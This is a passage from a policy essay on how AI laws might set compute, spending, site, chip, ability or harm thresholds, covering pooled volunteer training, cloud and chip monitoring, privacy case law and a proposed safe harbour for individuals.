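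If a law required a licence above 10²³ FLOP, the pool's organiser would be the best person to apply for it, as the growers' association does under Germany's cannabis law. She chooses the model and the data, and her server has to record each machine's work anyway to combine the results, so she can tell when the total is approaching the threshold.

The software's author may never have heard of this run. If he published a general program for training over the internet, holding him responsible would be like charging a maker of deposit slips with structuring. The banking statute covers people who help only if they share the purpose of avoiding the report. By that standard, the author would be liable if he designed the program to hide unlicensed runs. He would also be liable, as an organiser, if he ran the server.

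Under the securities rule, each of the 1,000 volunteers would have to file a report, producing 1,000 reports about one model. Under the fourth clause of the draft, they would only need to know whether the run had a licence. The regulator could publish a list of licensed runs for volunteers to check before joining. This would give ordinary people more certainty than a personal allowance, because they would not have to calculate their own FLOP.

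The draft depends on finding an organiser. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a pool can be centralised. A single server may combine the results, or an organisation may tell the machines what to do. Either arrangement would give the pool an organiser under the third clause. In a network with no central operator, the person who started the run could be liable for starting it but might be unable to stop it.

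A legislature could require every large pool to have someone who can stop the training run. That would end some projects whose whole aim is to run without such a person, and it would bind only organisers the law can reach. Officials would have another chance to intervene when the finished model is used. Kryś and colleagues note that running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised computers, which are mostly in large clusters.

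### What cloud companies can see

A rule that counts compute by model is useful only if someone can find out how much went into each model. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

Cloud companies are the easiest place to start because their billing records already cover each customer's chips, hours and network connections. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code. A student renting eight chips would stay far below the level that triggers the first warning.

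Software can also estimate what the chips are doing. In tests on one set of records, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if large training runs were rare, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software was wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. It would catch 95 of the runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who are trying to mislead them.

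The provider must also know who the customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered even a foreign student renting one chip. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access applies only to large amounts of computing power.

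One cloud provider's records don't show what a customer rents from others. Kryś and colleagues think officials might detect a run spread across several providers from how much data the machines exchange and which internet addresses they contact. They think this would be difficult, though, unless the providers shared information. Banks face the same problem with deposits at other banks, and the banking system handles it by collecting reports centrally. Cloud providers could likewise report large customers to one office.

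### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapheap. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term because fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023. A register of data-centre chips would cover a limited number of owners, but extending it to gaming cards would add millions.

Location checks show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

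The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have allowed on-site inspections or certificates from American companies. Nvidia has objected to back doors and kill switches, but CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a provision that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

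The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks' office, reported that the Senate was expected to add the chip bill to the annual defence bill. The chip bill concerns exports, so it would not require officials to locate a card that an American buys and keeps at home. A manufacturer might still find it simpler to build the same feature into every card.

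Ansari rates 20 tools of this kind by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means that a tool needs engineering work but no basic research. The table gives eight of them, with what each could reveal about a home computer:

| Tool | What it detects | Ansari's rating | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips rented and hours of use | Deployable now | Nothing |
| Workload classification | Whether rented chips are probably training a model | Deployable now with cooperative customers | Nothing |
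| Customer checks | Who is renting | Near-term | Nothing |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, steady use of electricity at one site | Deployable now, for rough detection | Very little |
| Chip register | Who owns a chip | Near-term | Ownership, if the law covered gaming cards |
| Location checks by software | A chip's approximate location | Near-term | Approximate location, if the card had the feature |
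| Counters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | Total use, on future cards |
| Inspection | What equipment is on the premises | Deployable now | Everything, but officials would have to enter |

The tools that work now are mostly useful for data centres. Counters inside chips could measure computing in people's homes, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A counter also gives only a total. To tell whether a thousand volunteers had trained one model, officials would need to know which model each card had worked on, which would require collecting much more private information.

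Ansari also cites Puri's warning that lowering the metering limits far enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Other researchers Ansari discusses warn that intrusive monitoring of computing could infringe civil liberties.

### Heat from a garage

American police face limits on collecting even indirect signs of what people do at home. In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under powerful lamps in his Oregon house. From a car on the street, they pointed a thermal camera at the house for a few minutes and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the scan, along with informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

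In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was a search and that the agents had needed a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this rule applies when the government uses a device not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the agents had merely measured heat that had already left the house.

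A garage full of graphics cards gives off heat much as Kyllo's lamps did, so the ruling would protect it from the same kind of scan. That protection may be weakening, because shops now sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone, and a court might decide that these are in general public use. The Court didn't object to the agents' use of Kyllo's electricity bills.

### Readings every fifteen minutes

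A smart electricity meter records much more than a monthly bill does. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity company, installed smart meters that took a reading every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 a month. A group of residents sued because such readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they use.

In 2018 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, agreed with the residents that collecting the readings was a search. It rejected the argument that the residents had voluntarily shared the information, since they had no other way to get electricity at home. But it ruled for the city because it found the search reasonable. The city wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the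 city took readings more often or gave other officials easy access to them.

A programme that searched meter readings for illegal AI training would lack the features that saved Naperville's programme. It would also find very little. An RTX 4090 at full power draws about 450 watts, less than most electric heaters, and uses nearly 11 kilowatt-hours if it runs all day. Training BLOOM, a large open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. The pool of 1,000 volunteers would use three times as much, but the extra use on each volunteer's meter could be mistaken for a heater left on.

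Companies have less protection from searches than householders, and courts allow some inspections of closely regulated businesses without a warrant. A law could therefore require data centres to admit inspectors without extending that requirement to homes.

### China's miners

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to monitoring homes, and its ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how much determined enforcement can achieve. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers around the clock, which uses a great deal of electricity. They usually combine their work in pools. The government announced a crackdown on mining in May 2021 and banned it nationwide in September.

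The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 44% in May 2021 and zero in July 2021. The estimate was back up to about 22% by September and was 21% in January 2022. The centre based these estimates on the internet addresses of miners in a few cooperating pools, so miners who hid their location could appear to be in another country. Mining there probably never stopped completely, and the centre's researchers suspected that some miners in China had kept working in secret.

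Hashrate Index, an industry data service, estimated that China had about 14% of Bitcoin mining in October 2025. The network's computing power had grown more than sixfold since May 2021, so by these estimates miners in China were doing about twice as much computing as just before the ban. Much of the growth came from faster machines, and many of the miners were probably businesses near power plants with cheap electricity rather than people at home.

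Cryptocurrency mining is easier to continue in secret than pooled training, because it needs only a slow connection and pays the machine's owner immediately. Volunteers who train a model exchange far more data and may earn nothing, so fewer of them would probably defy a ban.

China's mining ban worked much better against large sites than against mining as a whole. Big mining companies moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere because they could not hide warehouses that used as much electricity as a town. A government that wanted to keep frontier training out of its territory might be satisfied with that result. But to stop people from pooling their home computers, it would have to look for machines that use much less power than the miners' did, and search far more intrusively than China did.

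## Which line would hold best?

A law that adds up everyone's contributions still has to specify what to count. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed measuring a model's training compute, its developer's spending, the site that houses the chips, the chips themselves, the model's abilities, or the harm people do with it. Each can be judged by the five tests from the first section: whether it is certain, catches its target, survives pooling, survives technical progress, and can be enforced without searching homes.

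### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold mainly to decide which models a regulator hears about and which companies must study their models' risks. They would let officials impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as officials could lift them once a model proved harmless. They think most rules about AI should not depend on training compute.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by Cohere, a company that trains AI models, disputes both steps of the reasoning behind compute thresholds. It argues that more compute does not necessarily make a model more capable, because cleaner data, better designs and later refinement also help. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The paper also argues that a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, because the danger also depends on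 how people use it. Cohere contrasts compute with birth weight, where doctors have good evidence linking low weight to harm.

The two models in that example differed less in compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's total of about 4 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Falcon but not Llama-3 8B, the better model.

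Heim and Koessler reply that better measures, such as tests of what a model can do, are much harder to apply and come too late to serve as a first filter. They rely partly on other laws to deal with small but dangerous models. Their defence is stronger for reporting rules than for bans, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork under a reporting rule but has to give up the model under a ban.

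### Regulating the company

Dean Ball doubted that compute thresholds would last. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate large AI companies as a whole, identifying them by measures such as their spending on AI research and development. This approach could cover a company's security and how its staff use unreleased models, which can matter as much as any single training run. A company also couldn't escape regulation by training several medium-sized models instead of a large one.

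A spending test gives individuals more certainty than any other line. If the threshold were a billion dollars a year, people training models at home would know they were below it without calculating anything, even as graphics cards got faster.

The main objection is that dangerous models may become cheap. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost less than $5 million in three years. Supporters can answer that the large companies will usually have reached that ability first, so the regulator will already know about the danger, but that knowledge wouldn't give it any power over a smaller company that later builds such a model.

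Pools of volunteers' computers are a bigger problem. The 116,000 graphics cards that could in theory reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would use about $19 million of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, which the volunteers would pay for. The organiser might pay only for a server and a few salaries. A law could count donated computing at its market price, but at the rent assumed earlier, that would come to only $140 million.

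The law would also have to say which spending counts. Ball's draft statute defines frontier research and development as activity intended to develop or train advanced models on "extensive, diverse datasets". A company with a large translation business could argue for years about how much of its budget fits that definition.

### Twenty megawatts

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of the sites themselves. It treats everything on one site, or on connected sites under common control, as a single data centre if it meets either of these conditions:

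- Its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid.
- Its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".

Many gaming computers have liquid cooling, but no home draws anywhere near 20 megawatts, which would power about 44,000 RTX 4090s. The other condition, running a model "at scale", has no numerical threshold, and the bill has no exemption for individuals. A man who runs a free chatbot for 5,000 strangers from a rack in his garage might meet that condition, in which case he couldn't add another card. A court would probably decide that Congress meant something much larger, but he would risk a ruling against him.

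The vague condition, "at scale", is useful because it would probably cover a company's sites even if the number alone did not. For example, a company could build ten 19-megawatt sites far apart, and none would be covered by the number. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, each site could hold about 13,500 H100s and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in seven months.

A pool of volunteers' home computers would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because the homes are on separate sites and have separate owners. A prosecutor could argue that the internet makes the homes "otherwise connected" and that the organiser operates every machine, but this stretches a definition written for buildings.

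The site is the right thing to measure for some harms. The bill would require public reports on each data centre's noise, water and energy use, and a noisy building disturbs its neighbours whatever its computers are doing. The site is less suited to dealing with dangerous models, because existing data centres could continue training them. Supporters can reply that the largest sites have been growing so fast that even a freeze would change a great deal.

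### Sixteen chips

The strictest hardware proposals come from people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every kind of thinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement from MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

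To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. That is about 48 RTX 4090s by rated speed, so a single gaming computer falls far below the threshold even if gaming cards count. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight of the best GPUs of 2024, or roughly 24 gaming cards.

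A fixed limit on hardware would take a long time to affect ordinary owners. If performance at a given price doubles every two years, home cards will go from a third of an H100 today to 16 H100-equivalents in about eleven years.

Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. The register would therefore make a secret run slow for anyone working alone. A hundred owners of such clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days by pooling them, if coordination did not slow the run. They would be breaking the ban on training, but none of them would be on the register.

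Scher and colleagues think enforcement is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 16 H100 chips draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home, so officials trying to find every small cluster would have to search some innocent people's garages. They could avoid this by concentrating on clusters of thousands of chips and accepting that they would miss the small ones.

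The proposal would also affect home users whose own computing stayed far below its limits. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could lawfully train new ones at that scale for them to download. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They prefer this to a race that they believe could end in human extinction, and a reader who shares that belief will consider the loss of better home models minor by comparison.

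### Dangerous traits

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

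This kind of line applies directly to the abilities that people fear. It could cover the drug-design tool MegaSyn, which every compute threshold would miss. Pooling and better training methods make no difference, because the line applies regardless of how a system was made.

Schlangen objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. The sponsors themselves have said that today's models can hack into computers, another listed trait, and can automate research. He also cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with the research. Deception is an even broader category, since a small open-weight model on a home computer will write a convincing lie if its owner asks for one.

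The word "possess" matters most for personal computing. Somebody who keeps a copy of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can write working attacks on Firefox, may possess a system with a banned trait. The criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, according to Schlangen, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports sentences of up to 20 years in some cases. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban on superintelligence to any "person or entity" and mentioned no exemption for individuals. The ban also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities, which few people could judge about a file they had downloaded.

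Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's temporary pause on advanced systems does have a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The bill also describes a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A court might decide that a small model's lies could not lead to it, but that possibility offers little reassurance to someone facing prison. Casar now also talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would probably spare most home users, depending on how its drafters defined recursive self-improvement.

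### Waiting for harm

Schlangen's wider complaint is that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. Barkley's case for a right to compute rests on a similar idea. If the law punished only harmful conduct, it would need no exemption for personal computing, because computing itself would not be an offence. People already know that they may not break into a hospital's network. Police would investigate after a crime, with a warrant for a particular suspect's house, and a pool of volunteers would face no penalty unless it did something harmful.

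Punishment works badly for harms that nobody can undo. Scher and colleagues argue that humanity might get no second chance after losing control of a superintelligent system. Even for lesser disasters, the threat of a lawsuit stops working as a deterrent once the damage exceeds what the defendant owns. A company with tens of billions of dollars could not cover the damage from a pandemic, and a hobbyist could not cover even the damage to one hospital.

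The law can act before harm occurs by punishing attempts or by requiring checks at a later stage, such as when someone orders the DNA to make a pathogen. These measures would help against people who intend harm, but they would do much less about a system that causes harm its developer never intended, perhaps before its release.

This disagreement is partly about facts. People who expect AI disasters to come mainly from criminals have good reason to regulate conduct, while people who expect them to come from training itself need a rule that applies before or during training.

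### The six lines compared

| What the law measures | Certainty for individuals | Catches its target | Survives pooling | Survives technical progress | Enforcement without searching homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good | Fair; misses small, specialised models | Good, if the law counts by model | Poor, unless someone updates the number | Good for data centres, poor for pools |
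| Company spending | Very good | Fair; misses cheap laboratories | Poor | Good for individuals, poor for safety | Good |
| Site | Good at 20 megawatts, poor for "at scale" | Good for local harms, poor for dangerous models | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Chips | Good | Good for large-scale training | Fair | Fair | Poor, if officials look for small clusters |
| Abilities | Poor | Good in principle | Good | Good | Poor, if possession is a crime |
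| Harmful use | Very good | Poor for harm that nobody can undo | Good | Good | Good |

A line based on training compute would hold best because it has the fewest weaknesses that careful drafting can't fix. An aggregation rule deals with much of the pooling problem, and other laws can cover specialised models. Deciding how to update the compute threshold is harder.

### Must the threshold fall?

Heim and Koessler think it isn't obvious whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better methods let developers train more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and cheaper computing brings in more small developers, for whom the duties are a heavier burden. Both are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society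 can cope with attacks.

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting the threshold to do different things. If its purpose is to alert officials to models with abilities nobody has seen before, it can rise with the frontier. A legislature could set it at a tenth of the previous year's largest training run, for example. Cohere's suggestion of "dynamic" thresholds could lead to something like this. Individuals would then stay under the threshold indefinitely, since a single home graphics card falls further behind the largest runs every year.

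A compute limit meant to keep a particular ability out of circulation has to fall as that ability takes less compute to train. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement starts. To keep models no more capable than those trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, a government would have to keep lowering the limit. If the required compute fell threefold each year, the limit would reach about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one home graphics card can perform in a year, in about five years. If it fell tenfold each year, that would take about two and a half years.

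Each tenfold cut would bring in a new group of people. The table uses the same rent and chip speeds as before.

| Threshold | Rent for one run | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | The largest AI companies |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | Small companies and large university projects |
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | Research groups, and pools like the one behind Covenant-72B |
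| 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | A student with a grant, or one home card in three years |
| 10²¹ FLOP | $1,400 | One home card in about four months |

Universities and small companies would therefore be covered well before most hobbyists, and they could help oppose further cuts. Fine-tuning would stay exempt longest. The 22-minute run used less than 1/2,000 of the lowest threshold in the table, and the student who rents eight H100s for a weekend uses about half that threshold.

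The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could keep the limit from falling by slowing the growth in what a given amount of compute can do. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow, covering work that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement. If the restrictions worked, a hobbyist's graphics card could stay exempt from the law for much longer. But she might be barred from pursuing a training method she discovered on it. Officials would check on researchers through interviews and informants.

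### Combining them

Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with other measures. Capability tests would help find the most dangerous models, and counting users would identify the ones most people depend on. If the law required capability tests only for models above a high compute threshold, hobbyists would not have to test their own models, as they would if the tests applied to every model.

It also matters whether the law joins its tests with "and" or "or". A law that covered only developers who passed both 10²⁶ FLOP and a spending threshold would exempt a pool with a poor organiser. One that applied all its duties to anyone who passed either test could bury that organiser in paperwork meant for a company with thousands of staff. Giving each test its own duties avoids both problems, much as California's revenue test adds duties for large companies. Such a law might have four parts:

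1. Anyone who organises a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP must report it, and the total includes all the computing that others contribute.
2. The regulator tests those models for dangerous abilities and restricts only the ones that have them.
3. Companies that spend more than a set amount on AI also face audits and security rules.
4. An individual who trains or modifies a model for their own purposes has no duties until they have used more than 10²³ FLOP on it.

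The last part is a safe harbour, a promise that people who stay within it are not breaking the law. Its purpose is to protect them even if officials later lower the threshold, which starts a thousand times higher. It would be of little use if the same officials could shrink it, so changing it should take a vote. CongressDocket's summary of S. 2938, a Senate bill on advanced AI, describes a suitable procedure, in which the energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

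This design would protect the student with eight rented chips and someone who fine-tuned a model for 22 minutes. A billionaire who trained a frontier model for fun would not be protected, because he would exceed 10²³ FLOP long before he finished. The safe harbour would cover volunteers in a pool for their own small contributions, but the organiser would still have to report a run that passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

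People who fear small, capable models will object to the last part. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of ten each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²³ in three years, and individuals could then train a model to have it without telling anyone. If the compute fell by a factor of three each year, reaching that point would take a little over six years. A legislature could respond by making the safe harbour expire on a set date unless renewed, but that would give home users less certainty.

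Publishing would need separate treatment, because a safe harbour that covered it without limit would let hobbyists post banned models. S. 2938 counts an open-source release of an advanced system as deployment, according to the bill text at Congress.wiki.

Possession is harder still, because a legislature that thinks a published model could help kill thousands of people is unlikely to let individuals keep copies. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 suggests a fairer way to write such a prohibition. It banned particular guns by name as well as by features, and it let people keep large magazines made before it took effect. A ban on dangerous models could likewise name each one. Letting people keep their old copies would defeat its purpose, but the law could give them a few months to delete those copies before possession became a crime.
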